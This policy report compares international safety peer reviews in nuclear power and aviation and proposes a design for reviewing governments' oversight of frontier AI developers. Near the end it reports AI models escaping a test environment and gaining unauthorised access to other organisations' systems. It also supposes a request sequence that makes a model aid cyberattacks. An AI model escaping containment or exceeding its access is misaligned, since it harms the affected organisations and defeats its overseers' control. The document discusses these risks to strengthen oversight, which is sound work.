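The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets international nuclear safety standards and sends teams to plants to see how staff work. It sends an Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) only when a government asks for one, usually 18 to 24 months ahead. The reviewers watch work at the plant, talk to staff and examine areas such as training, maintenance and emergency plans. They make a recommendation where the plant falls short of IAEA standards and a suggestion where it could improve in other ways.

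Relying on invitations lets missions reach countries outside the treaty. Iran does not appear among the convention's parties, but it hosted a mission at its Bushehr plant in 2018.

The IAEA gives the plant, its owner and the regulator 90 days with the report before lifting restrictions on it, unless the government objects. It also publishes common findings without naming the plants, so that managers elsewhere can learn from them without anyone being embarrassed in public. Of the 15 plants reviewed from 2016 to 2018, eight had problems with storing and controlling chemicals, and at three the management did not encourage staff to report deficiencies, according to the IAEA's *OSART Mission Highlights 2016-2018*.

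About 18 months after a mission, three to five members of the team return to check on progress. They interview staff, read documents and inspect the plant, according to the IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?* The 14 follow-up visits from 2016 to 2018 covered 228 issues.

| | Resolved | Satisfactory progress | Insufficient progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 47% | 51% | 2% |
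| Suggestions | 55% | 43% | 2% |
| All issues | 52% | 46% | 2% |

The IAEA considers these results proof that the missions are effective. A longer analysis of 35 follow-ups from 2012 to 2018 found that more than 95 per cent of findings were resolved or progressing satisfactorily. These figures are more credible than the progress reports in the UN corruption reviews because outside experts checked on site. But they measure only implementation, and plants had fully resolved only about half the issues.

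The reviewers who judge progress at follow-up visits are also not fully independent, because they assess the response to their own team's advice on behalf of an agency that depends on governments inviting it back. Operators who have done little may also be slower to arrange a follow-up. By the end of 2018, the IAEA had carried out 204 missions and 141 follow-ups. Some of the gap exists because follow-ups became standard only in 1989 and the latest missions were not yet due for one. But a success rate that covers only the plants that had a second visit could make the programme look more effective than it is.

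The teams examine how people run a plant but do not assess whether its design is adequate, so a team could praise the emergency drills at a plant whose sea wall was too low.

### What reviewers told Japan before Fukushima

The IAEA's other main type of mission, the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), examines the government agency that regulates the plants. Japan hosted one in June 2007, less than four years before a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three of its reactors melted down.

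Ten senior regulators from nine countries spent six days reviewing Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), with help from IAEA staff. They read NISA's self-assessment, interviewed officials and industry representatives, and watched an inspection at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) contains ten recommendations, 18 suggestions and 17 good practices.

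The team found several weaknesses. NISA's inspectors could enter plants only at times set by law, so the team recommended letting them inspect at any time. It also asked NISA to make sure that companies learned from problems at foreign plants, and suggested changing how often senior staff rotated between jobs. NISA's director general, Kenkichi Hirose, received the draft findings on 30 June. A successor took over in July, five months before the IAEA issued the final report.

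The team was much less critical of NISA's independence. NISA belonged to the economics ministry, which also promoted nuclear power through its energy agency. IAEA standards require a regulator to be "effectively independent" of any body that promotes nuclear power or runs plants. The team concluded that NISA was effectively independent of the energy agency, and suggested only that the law could make the separation clearer. It also suggested that NISA build more trust with the companies it regulated.

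In 2012, an independent Japanese inquiry concluded that the relationship between NISA and Tokyo Electric Power, which owned Fukushima Daiichi, amounted to "regulatory capture", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. The foreign team's verdict was about NISA's independence from another part of the ministry, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other, but the standard also covered independence from companies. The inquiry held 900 hours of hearings, whereas the team had six days and the cooperation of the agency it was reviewing. Regulatory capture would have been hard to uncover under those conditions.

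None of the recommendations or suggestions concerned tsunamis or a long loss of power. The closest was a suggestion that NISA keep developing its approach to accidents worse than those a plant was designed to withstand. *Requirement for Qualification and Expertise of Nuclear Regulatory Body* (Morimoto and Sawada, 2021), a commentary by two Japanese nuclear specialists that first appeared in Japanese a few months after the accident, blames the accident mainly on inadequate assumptions about these two dangers. A Japanese guide from 1977 required plants to cope with about 30 minutes without power. After the United States tightened its requirements in 1988, its plants could last more than four hours, but Japan left it to the companies to prepare for longer blackouts. Morimoto and Sawada accept that a stricter rule might not have prevented the accident, though they think it would have left the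 operators better prepared.

Reviewers could ask whether a regulator regularly updates its old rules, even though it would be unfair to expect them to predict a tsunami from six days of interviews. Morimoto and Sawada say that NISA had no formal system for such updates. The 2007 team gave NISA good advice, to issue and update standards faster, but didn't identify a specific rule to check.

Follow-up failed more clearly. IRRS missions are voluntary, so nobody returned to check on the recommendations unless Japan asked, and Morimoto and Sawada reported in 2011 that it still had not. A new team visited for nearly two weeks in January 2016 and reviewed much more than power plants, including radioactive waste and emergency preparedness. It found that Japan's nuclear regulation had improved since the accident but that inspections still needed strengthening. A Japanese regulator told the Associated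 Press (2016) that the 2007 mission had raised the inspection problem and Japan had never acted on it. This time Japan had a follow-up mission, in January 2020.

Other countries have used the same voluntary system better. Voluntary reviews seem to work best for governments that already want to know what is wrong. In the 1990s, Sweden's regulator discovered that an open valve could throw debris into a reactor's emergency cooling system, a danger that no country's safety reviews had considered. The agency's director, who had worked on the plant's original safety review, asked the government for an international review of the agency's competence. The reviewers found many undocumented procedures, and the agency developed a quality management system in response. More recently, World Nuclear News' *UK strengthens nuclear regulation, IAEA mission finds* reports that the United Kingdom invited a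 team back to follow up on 24 recommendations and 19 suggestions from 2019. Belgium hosted a follow-up in March 2026.

### Reviews that operators keep to themselves

The companies that run nuclear plants also review one another. They set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, after the Chernobyl disaster, and it now covers more than 400 reactors. An accident at one plant can turn voters against all the others, so operators have a strong interest in how well their foreign counterparts run theirs. A team from outside the company visits a plant and compares it with the industry's best practice. WANO then scores the plant from one (best) to five and gives the score to the company's chief executive.

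WANO does not publish the scores it gives nuclear plants. Confidentiality makes it easier for a shift supervisor to admit that staff skip a step in a procedure when short of time, and it lets reviewers give a plant a bad score without alarming its neighbours or investors. The scores also allow a kind of peer pressure that the treaty meetings lack, because a chief executive can tell how the plant compares with others.

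After Fukushima, WANO began reviewing each plant every four years, with a follow-up halfway between reviews, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). A plant can deteriorate significantly in two years, so WANO has since started collecting data from every reactor each quarter. World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative* describes about 60 indicators, including whether the maintenance backlog is growing. WANO uses the results to decide how closely to work with each plant. This is a cheap way to spot problems between visits, and other reviews could copy it where what they assess can be measured regularly.

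Confidentiality prevents outsiders from judging whether these reviews work, whereas OSART missions at least have published figures on how many findings plants have resolved. It also keeps information from people in the industry. WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has not systematically collected the lessons from reviews of new reactors. Companies that have not yet joined WANO also cannot access its database of results, though some of them are building their first plant and probably have the most to learn from it.

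Neither OSART teams nor WANO's reviewers evaluate a plant's design, so a company could do well in both reviews without anyone asking whether its plant could survive a large flood.

### Europe's public reviews

After Fukushima, the European Union ran stress tests on nuclear plants. Operators had to work out what would happen to their plants in an extreme earthquake or flood, or if they lost power and cooling, and how they would manage a severe accident. National regulators checked and reported on the results, and experts from other countries then reviewed the national reports. The reports were public, and governments drew up national action plans in response.

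Regulators have since used a similar procedure for narrower subjects. The European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG) ran its first topical review on ageing plants and its second, from 2021 to 2025, on fire. In the fire review, each country assessed a sample of its installations and published a report. Experts and members of the public submitted written questions, which the countries answered. Participants at two workshops then discussed the answers and the experts' draft findings, according to ENSREG's *Topical Peer Review Summary Report*. The review ended with findings on each country, and each country responds to its findings in an action plan.

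The public can follow almost every step. ENSREG's *Country specific reports TPR II* links to the national reports, the written replies and 22 country reviews. Outsiders can also take part without a government's invitation. The Joint Project, a group of campaigners, hired an expert to look for open questions in the reports of Hungary, the Czech Republic, Bulgaria and Poland, according to its *Participation in the ENSREG Topical Peer Review II on Fire Protection* (2025). More than 130 people attended the closing public event in June 2025.

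Focusing on one subject makes this openness more useful. A report on fire safety can deal with a particular barrier or alarm, while a report on a country's whole nuclear programme has to be general. A narrow focus also leads to commitments that others can check. After the review of ageing, for example, countries promised better monitoring and testing of concealed pipework, according to ENSREG's *Topical Peer Reviews*. But every other subject has to wait. The fire review took about four years, and the British action plan came out only in September 2026.

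National regulators also present the results at home. The British regulator announced its plan under the headline *Regulator confirms UK nuclear fire safety standards are robust following European-wide review* (2026). But the review's report was public, so readers could compare it with the regulator's account, which they could not do with a confidential WANO review.

Anyone can use ENSREG's published material to count how many promises countries have kept. That count would measure implementation, but it would not establish that the review caused it, because Fukushima gave every regulator a reason to act with or without a review.

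### How aviation audits became compulsory and public

ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, sets safety standards, but each government must license its own pilots, certify its aircraft and supervise its airlines. In 1995 some governments complained that ICAO had no way of knowing whether the others were doing this. ICAO responded with a voluntary programme that covered only pilot licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. ICAO shared the results only with the government concerned.

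ICAO's voluntary programme assessed 67 countries in two years and confirmed that weak oversight was a worldwide problem. In 1997 the heads of national aviation authorities recommended a mandatory programme, and ICAO's members approved one the following year. From January 1999, every country had to undergo an audit. ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits* explains that each government had to sign the same agreement, without changing a word, so none could negotiate an easier audit. ICAO paid for the audits from its regular budget, so they no longer depended on donations.

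ICAO then opened up the results in stages.

| Date | Other governments could see | The public could see |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1999 | A summary of each audit | Nothing |
| From 2004 | The entire report | A summary |
| Mid-2008 | The entire report | A one-page chart or the full report, as each government chose |

Confidentiality at the start probably helped governments agree to the audits. The voluntary assessments then produced the evidence that persuaded them to make audits compulsory. The UN corruption reviews were compulsory for the convention's members from the start, but members have kept full publication voluntary. The difference suggests that reviews become more open when someone proposes each step and governments see a reason to agree, not simply because participants get used to them.

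One reason may have been that the confidential audits were not achieving enough. The Flight Safety Foundation (2007) quotes a reference to 36 states, almost a fifth of ICAO's members, that had made little progress on the deficiencies auditors had found. Canada's transport minister, Lawrence Cannon, said in 2006 that most governments had been reluctant to disclose their results because dealing with scrutiny takes time and effort, but he called scrutiny essential to improving safety.

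ICAO also gave governments two years' notice before publication so that they could correct problems first, as Aviation Week's *ICAO Sets Two-Year Timeframe To Publish Safety Audit Data* reported. Such notice can be useful because it gives a minister a deadline for fixing an embarrassing fault. By mid-2008, every member had agreed to publish something. But the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) pointed out that a government could choose to release only a one-page chart, and it was unclear how well this served accountability.

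In 2007, ICAO's members added a separate rule for the most serious problems. If auditors find a "significant safety concern", the government must resolve it immediately, and ICAO tells all the other members if the government does not. In 2010, the members asked ICAO to find a way to make these concerns public. Between 2011 and 2013, ICAO gradually replaced its fixed cycle of audits with continuous monitoring, which directs more attention to countries with greater risks.

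### Did publication make flying safer?

ICAO says greater transparency led governments to fix problems faster, but gives no figures. The claim is plausible but difficult to test.

Serious accidents are so rare that an accident-free period in one country is weak evidence that an audit worked. Suppose a country has one fatal airline accident every five years on average. If accidents happen independently of one another, it has a 37 per cent chance of having none in the next five years, even if nothing changes. If better oversight halved the risk, that chance would rise to only 61 per cent. Researchers would have to combine data from many countries over many years, during which aircraft and air traffic control also improve. ICAO's own safety oversight scores change more often, but they measure how well governments supervise their airlines, not whether fewer planes crash.

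The opening of the audits also affected all members at about the same time, so no group of countries kept secret audits for comparison. Comparing governments that published full reports with those that chose the one-page chart would not solve this, because governments with good results have less reason to withhold the full report.

The effect of publishing ICAO's audits is also hard to isolate because other authorities penalise airlines from countries with weak oversight. The US Federal Aviation Administration itself assesses whether foreign governments meet ICAO's standards, and airlines from countries that fail cannot start new services to the United States. The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006, when ICAO was preparing to publish its audits. ICAO's audits carry no such penalty. A government that hired more inspectors in 2007 might have done so because of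 the coming publication, or because its national airline wanted to start flights to the United States.

Researchers could reduce this problem by concentrating on countries whose airlines had no prospect of flying to the United States or Europe:

effect of publication alone ≈ change after publication among countries with no such routes at stake − change expected without publication

The last term is the least reliable because it would have to be estimated from earlier trends. Such countries also tend to be poor, and may lack inspectors even if they want to improve. But if oversight improved only where countries stood to lose valuable routes, the restrictions probably caused the improvement. FATF's lists raise the same problem.

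### Running confidential and public reviews together

Confidential and public reviews can coexist. A European plant can have a WANO team one year and an ENSREG review of its fire protection the next, while its government reports to the other parties to the convention. After Fukushima, WANO started reviewing plants more often while European regulators were publishing more, so public reviews evidently did not deter operators from confidential ones. The IAEA says it also coordinates its missions with WANO, which limits the burden on plants that host both.

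Confidential visits seem better suited to finding out how staff behave on a night shift, and public reviews to holding governments to their promises. This is an inference from how the reviews operate, as nobody has compared countries that have both kinds of review with countries that have only one. It fits the finding that openness adds pressure but makes learning harder.

Operators or governments could misuse a confidential review by, for example, telling the public that international experts had approved a plant when the report was full of criticism. Reviewers could make such misuse harder by publishing basic facts, such as the date of the last review, the number of unresolved findings and whether a follow-up has taken place. The IAEA's anonymous counts are also a useful model, because the public can see which problems are common without learning who admitted to them.

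Another danger is that each review leaves the same subject to the others. Before Fukushima, Japan could host experts on running plants and experts on regulation, and neither group would have had the job of judging whether a particular plant was built to survive a tsunami. More reviews of the same kinds would not have helped, so whoever adds a review should first list what the existing ones leave out.

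A confidential review also needs a way to disclose serious findings. ICAO's rule is to disclose significant safety concerns more widely unless the government fixes them quickly. Under a similar rule for IAEA missions, with a deadline that allowed time to change the law, other governments could have learned well before 2016 that Japan's inspectors still could not enter a nuclear plant whenever they wanted.

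## Designing an international review of AI oversight

None of the main international arrangements on AI sends officials from one government to examine how well another government oversees its frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. But several arrangements do part of this work, and a review could build on them.

### What exists in December 2026

| Arrangement | Subject | Who checks | What it lacks as a peer review |
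|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Process reporting framework | Companies' accounts of how they manage risk | Nobody outside the company | Outside checks, and any examination of governments |
| Joint testing by national AI institutes | Particular models | The institutes | Recommendations to governments |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | What governments do to carry out the treaty | The other parties, using governments' own reports | Visits by foreign experts |
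| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | AI in general | 40 experts, then all UN members in discussion | Findings on individual countries |
| White House accord | Six companies' safety controls | An auditor that each company hires | Other governments, and a common standard |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | How developers manage risk | Independent experts | Any stated check on governments |

The G7 countries began the Hiroshima Process in 2023. Companies choose whether to answer the questions in its reporting framework, and the OECD publishes the answers. When the framework started in 2025, nobody outside the company had to check that the answers were true. The G7 updated the framework in May 2026, but the leaders did not mention it in their statements at their summit that June (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

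Governments set up national AI institutes mainly to test advanced models, and the institutes have tested some models together. Joint testing can reveal that two institutes measure the same behaviour differently, much as Ho's paired food inspectors found they disagreed about the same kitchen. But testing a model does not show how a government responds when a developer ignores a bad result.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, comes closest to a peer review because it deals with governments. Each party must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. But governments don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, which could exclude some of the most important work on frontier models.

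The UN's scientific panel presented its first report in July 2026 at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel's chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. The Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in May 2027, so it could not follow up on any recommendations it might make.

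Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the voluntary White House accord in September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee that receives the auditor's reports. The companies have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor or what counts as a conflict of interest, so a firm could assess controls that it helped to design. Desai's company sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is sound.

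Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate the Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails", one of which is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing risks. It does not explain who would appoint the experts. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is due to publish details of new standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting.

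Other governments may ask why they should accept checks that Britain has not made compulsory at home. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Britain's AI minister defended voluntary testing in August 2026 but did not rule out a law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces dedicated legislation.

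### Bodies modelled on the IAEA, ICAO and FATF

Researchers have proposed more ambitious institutions, mostly by adapting existing ones. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization modelled on ICAO, FATF and the International Maritime Organization. It would certify jurisdictions rather than companies. Its reviewers would check whether France's rules and supervision, for example, met an agreed standard, and would leave France to regulate each French developer. This is close to a peer review of oversight, but other states could also refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified jurisdictions.

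In the same year, Lewis Ho and colleagues (not the Ho of the food inspection trial) described four possible institutions. One would set standards for advanced AI and might monitor whether states followed them.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) prefers the IAEA as a model. The proposed agency would set standards, spread the benefits of AI and monitor individual companies and data centres. It would start by comparing companies' promises with national rules and auditors' findings, and might eventually send inspectors. Under a second agreement, only states with certified regulation could import the most advanced AI chips.

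Critics doubt that nuclear institutions are a good guide for AI oversight. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found several common objections: the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, software is harder to track than uranium, AI develops faster than institutions can respond, private companies do much of the work, and governments agree less about the danger than they did after the bombing of Hiroshima. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that the AI industry might capture a new regulator.

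Belfield answers some of these objections. Training a frontier model takes a huge amount of equipment and electricity, so inspectors could monitor the training even though the finished product is only software. Belfield also expected tests of new models to produce evidence that governments could agree on about the risks. The point about equipment is convincing, but monitoring training does not help once someone has copied a finished model.

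Agreement looks less likely now than in September 2024, when Belfield was writing. At that time, an executive order required American developers to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Before the 2026 Global Dialogue, governments told the UN that their first priority was building capacity, while most other groups put safety first.

Hatz argues that comparing two fields can be useful even when they differ, because we can also learn from past failures. In 1946, for instance, the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Governments without frontier developers, or with less advanced ones, might be similarly suspicious of an AI review designed by the leading countries.

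The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from a group led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, proposes a framework centred on the United Nations. This approach might seem fairer, but it could be as slow as the UN corruption reviews.

### How AI differs from earlier fields

Almost every member of the Working Group on Bribery has exporters that might pay bribes, so reviewers know their own countries will face the same questions. Frontier AI is much more concentrated. According to the UN panel's report, as summarised by Tanner and colleagues, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent. Most governments in an AI review would therefore examine how others oversee a kind of company they don't have themselves. They would have less reason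 to be lenient for fear of setting a precedent, but governments that host developers could dismiss them as inexperienced.

Developers also hold most of the evidence, and many governments have no legal right to see it. Under an American order from June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release. The framework for this access was confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it.

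*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found a similar lack of authority elsewhere. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had at least one provision on evaluating or verifying AI, but only six of these provisions were in binding law, and only four of those six required evaluation. Reviewers may find that a government knows almost nothing about a model, which would itself be an important finding.

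Another problem is which standards to review against. FATF's assessors have 40 recommendations, and ICAO's auditors have detailed rules on licensing pilots, but the basic methods for AI are still unsettled. In November 2026, AISI's leaders told the prime minister that there were "no known methods" for making sure that a model always acts as its developers intend, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026).

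Even simple numerical rules go out of date. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation to raise this threshold tenfold, and reports that the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, growth in computing power would offset a tenfold increase in the threshold in about 20 months.

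The models themselves also change between reviews. The UN panel found that the software tasks AI agents can handle were doubling in size roughly every four to seven months. The growth between two reviews would then be:

growth = 2^(months between reviews ÷ months per doubling)

This works out to between 11 and 64 times over two years, and more than 100 times over four years even at the slower rate. A reactor, by contrast, may run for decades with much the same design. A verdict on a particular AI model would be out of date almost as soon as it was published, so reviewers would do better to examine how the authorities deal with each new model.

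Finally, some findings are dangerous to publish. A report that explains how to get around a model's safeguards could immediately help an attacker. AISI already says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods because its work is sensitive.

### A worked design for 20 states

Suppose 20 states agree to review one another's oversight of frontier AI developers. Only four host such a developer, but companies and public services in the other 16 use these developers' models.

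The governments first need a standard. Nobody can yet define a safe model precisely, so the standard covers what the authorities do. A host government must be able to obtain test results and reports of serious incidents. It must have someone independent of the developer test each frontier model before release, record whether it considers the safeguards adequate, and act if it considers them inadequate. The other governments must be able to get information about the models in use in their countries and respond when something goes wrong. The plenary updates the standard every year. A government could meet all of these requirements and still allow the release of a dangerous model, so passing the review would not certify any model as safe.

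The table gives the main choices and the basis for each. "Evidence" means that studies of other reviews support the choice, "analogy" means that an existing review does something similar, and "judgement" means that neither studies nor existing reviews settle the choice.

| Choice | Design | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers examine | How authorities handled particular models, as well as the law | Evidence: bribery fell after the OECD reviews focused on enforcement |
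| Reviewers | Government experts drawn by lot from a trained pool, with secretariat support | Analogy: FATF's training and the UN corruption reviews' lottery |
| Control of the text | The reviewers' findings stand unless all members except the reviewed state agree to change them | Analogy: FATF |
| Access to evidence | Reviewers choose the files and read them on site | Judgement |
| Publication | Closed discussion, then a public report without the dangerous details | Evidence, from participants' perceptions, for closing the discussion; judgement for what to remove |
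| Outside input | Anyone may submit evidence, in confidence if necessary | Analogy: UPR for open submissions; judgement for confidential ones |
| Follow-up | A progress report after six months and grades after 12 | Analogy for grading; judgement for the dates |
| Frequency | Every two years for host states and every four for the rest | Evidence that repetition helps; judgement for the intervals |

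Only the first and last rows are based on comparative estimates, which are about bribery and human rights. These estimates are reasons to try the same features for AI, but they don't predict how well the features would work.

#### Reviewers and workload

A team of six, each from a different country, reviews a host state and visits it for two weeks. The team has two people who test AI models, a cybersecurity specialist, a lawyer, an official who enforces AI rules and a regulator from another dangerous industry, such as nuclear power. The last member may know little about AI but should recognise when a regulator has become too close to the companies it supervises. For other states, a team of four, including one AI tester, visits for a week.

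The workload is modest:

reviews a year = (4 host states ÷ 2 years) + (16 other states ÷ 4 years) = 6

reviewers a year = (2 reviews × 6 people) + (4 reviews × 4 people) = 28

Each member therefore supplies 1.4 reviewers a year on average. The visits take 40 working weeks in total. If each reviewer also needs four weeks to prepare and write, the annual total is 152 weeks, or the equivalent of between three and four full-time jobs. The plenary needs three days a year if it spends half a day on each report.

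Finding the right people is harder. The six reviews need eight AI testers a year. Eleven of the 20 jurisdictions in the *Mapping* study had an AI institute or an equivalent. If the same proportion of this group had one, each institute would have to lend someone in most years. Britain has offered to share AISI's expertise with other countries, which could help train reviewers from states without an institute.

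Reviewers may not have worked for a frontier developer, or owned shares in one, within the past two years. This rule will exclude some of the best-qualified people, since many of them come from these companies. But the risk of industry capture is serious enough to justify a smaller pool.

#### Evidence from companies

Reviewers examine the government, but they need some evidence from developers to do so. The secretariat lists every frontier model released in the country since the last review, and the review team chooses two. The team then follows each model's file from the developer's first contact with the authorities to the release.

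For example, a developer may have reported that its model could not help an amateur break into a bank's computers. The authority's own test, two weeks before the planned release, showed that it could, but the developer still released the model on time. The reviewers ask who saw the test result, what the authority told the developer and whether anyone had the power to delay the release. They can answer these questions without repeating the test, but they may ask officials to run one in front of them, much as the IAEA's team watched Japanese inspectors at work.

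Reviewers read company documents in a secure room and take no copies. If the government cannot obtain a document, they note this in their report and count it against the government, as FATF does with missing evidence. This gives the government a reason to seek stronger legal powers, whereas relying on companies' goodwill would hide its lack of them. A government with those powers could still tell reviewers that a document did not exist, so they also take evidence in confidence from company employees, who may know otherwise.

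#### From questionnaire to next review

| Month | Step in the review of a host state |
|---|---|
| 0 | The government receives the questionnaire, and the secretariat invites outside evidence |
| 2 | The government answers, and the team chooses its two models |
| 3 | The team visits for two weeks |
| 5 | The government and three other experts comment on the draft |
| 6 | The plenary discusses and adopts the report |
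| 7 | The secretariat publishes it |
| 12 | The government reports on urgent recommendations |
| 18 | Two of the reviewers grade progress on every recommendation, and the plenary confirms the grades |
| 24 | The next full review begins |

The other 16 states follow the same steps up to month 18. After that, the secretariat checks their laws and unfinished recommendations once a year until the next full review. Each report marks at most five recommendations as key actions. A government that largely neglects any key action must send its minister to the plenary, no matter how many minor recommendations it has carried out.

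The two-year interval between reviews of the four host states is a compromise. Annual reviews would require only 12 more reviewers a year, but each would start six months after the plenary adopted the previous report, before most parliaments could change a law. To keep up with faster developments, any five members can ask for a short extra review after a serious incident. The members define in advance which incidents count as serious, because a government facing a scandal will tend to argue that its own does not qualify.

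### If the leading state refuses

The United States, which has the most important developers, might not join. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek article based on reporting by Politico, lists American reservations and Chinese ambitions among the obstacles to Britain's plan. By the UN panel's figures, a review without the United States would cover countries with at most 25 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Without China as well, that share would fall to about 10 per cent.

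Penalties are unlikely to persuade such a state. Trager and colleagues would restrict access to markets, and Belfield would restrict access to chips. But American companies design most advanced chips, and members that banned American models would lose many of the best models, so much of the harm would fall on the members.

The other 19 states could still begin, focusing more on how each of them deals with imported models. Reviewers might ask whether a health ministry had seen a developer's outside audit before it let hospitals use the model. If members agree to request the same documents, the developer has more reason to answer because 19 governments back the request. Members could also invite evidence from the absent state's AI institute. The American institute already has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

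A state that had not joined could observe plenary meetings, but it could not send reviewers until it accepted a review itself. Otherwise it would learn about other states' weaknesses without revealing its own. The hope would be that voluntary reviews become compulsory, as they did in aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) moved from voluntary assessments to compulsory audits within four years. However, ICAO already had nearly universal membership and agreed standards, and an AI review would have neither.

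This version would be worth having, but it could not establish what the leading government does when it learns that a model is dangerous. It might also encourage a rival review. Twenty-nine countries have signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. If there were two reviews, a country could choose the one it expected to be easier.

### A reviewer from a rival state

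If the leading powers do join, the lottery will often choose reviewers from countries that distrust the one under review. Suppose a host state regards three of the other 19 members as rivals, and the secretariat draws six countries at random. The chance of at least one rival on the team is:

1 − (16/19 × 15/18 × 14/17 × 13/16 × 12/15 × 11/14) ≈ 70 per cent

So this would be the usual situation. The host could dismiss the report as biased, as in the UPR. Espionage is a greater worry than in a bribery review because a reviewer who learns how a developer protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could help a government steal them. Hatz describes research by Ding on nuclear safety cooperation, which found that sharing more complex technology requires more trust because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

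The design limits what each reviewer sees rather than banning reviewers from rival countries. A ban would be simpler, but a government with many disputes could use it to get a team from friendly countries. All six reviewers read the laws, the authority's decisions and its correspondence with the company. Only two read the technical security files. The government chooses these two, but the secretariat must agree that at least one comes from a country that is not the government's military ally. If everyone drawn for the team comes from an allied country, the secretariat draws another name.

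The rival's reviewer can therefore still ask why the authority took four months to answer a warning, without learning how to exploit the weakness. The two reviewers with full access must confirm in writing that the files support the team's conclusions. The other four have to rely on their colleagues' word, which a rival government may not believe. Where distrust is that deep, a peer review can probably compare procedures but cannot verify security.

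The United States and China might refuse even this arrangement. In that case, they could begin by exchanging written questions about their laws and incident reporting, as governments do under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and leave visits for later.

### A report that reveals a weakness

Suppose the reviewers discover that a sequence of requests makes a widely used model help with cyberattacks, and that the authority has known about it since spring but has not told the developer to fix it. Publishing the sequence would be dangerous, but the reviewers could safely publish the delay, which is the more important finding about the government.

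The team tells the government and the developer about the sequence the same day, and the developer has 30 days to fix the weakness. The other members learn straight away that a serious problem exists and which model it affects, so that they can limit their own use of the model. They do not receive the sequence, because any of their intelligence services might want to use it. After the fix, or after 30 days if there is none, the public report describes the delay and the general type of weakness. This procedure resembles ICAO's rule on significant safety concerns, but the 30-day limit is a judgement, because some faults take longer to fix and attackers may find others sooner.

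A government will be tempted to call an embarrassing finding dangerous, so a panel of three decides what to leave out of the public report: one person from the secretariat, one member of the review team and one security specialist from a state with no frontier developer. They may remove only details that would help someone carry out an attack or steal a model. The report gives the number of passages removed, and the panel reconsiders them after a year. If the panel removed two passages, for example, readers would know that, and the government could not use those passages as an excuse to suppress the other 60 pages.

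The procedure works less well for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A developer can fix a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. The panel might therefore have to keep the details secret indefinitely, and its most useful recommendation would be what the authorities should check before the next release.

### The case for inspection or binding rules

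A government could go through this process and ignore the result. When a country neglects foreign bribery, more bribes are paid before the next review. A failure to control a frontier model could do damage that is much harder to reverse, and several new models may come out before the reviewers return. Voluntary disclosure also leaves outsiders dependent on what companies choose to report. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Inspectors with a right of entry might find cases that a company had missed or decided not to report.

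These are good reasons to want inspectors, but most of the tools they would need are not ready. Ansari assessed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI through hardware and found that those most useful for verifying a treaty were the least mature. One example is a chip that reliably counts its own operations. Ansari cites an estimate that such a chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

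Cruder methods already exist. Electricity use can reveal a large data centre, and software has identified AI training from patterns of computer activity with 95 per cent accuracy. But nobody has systematically tested that software against operators who are trying to hide their activity. These methods also show only that someone is training a model, not whether the model is dangerous or whether the government is supervising the developer properly. Inspectors would still need an agreed standard to judge those questions, as reviewers do.

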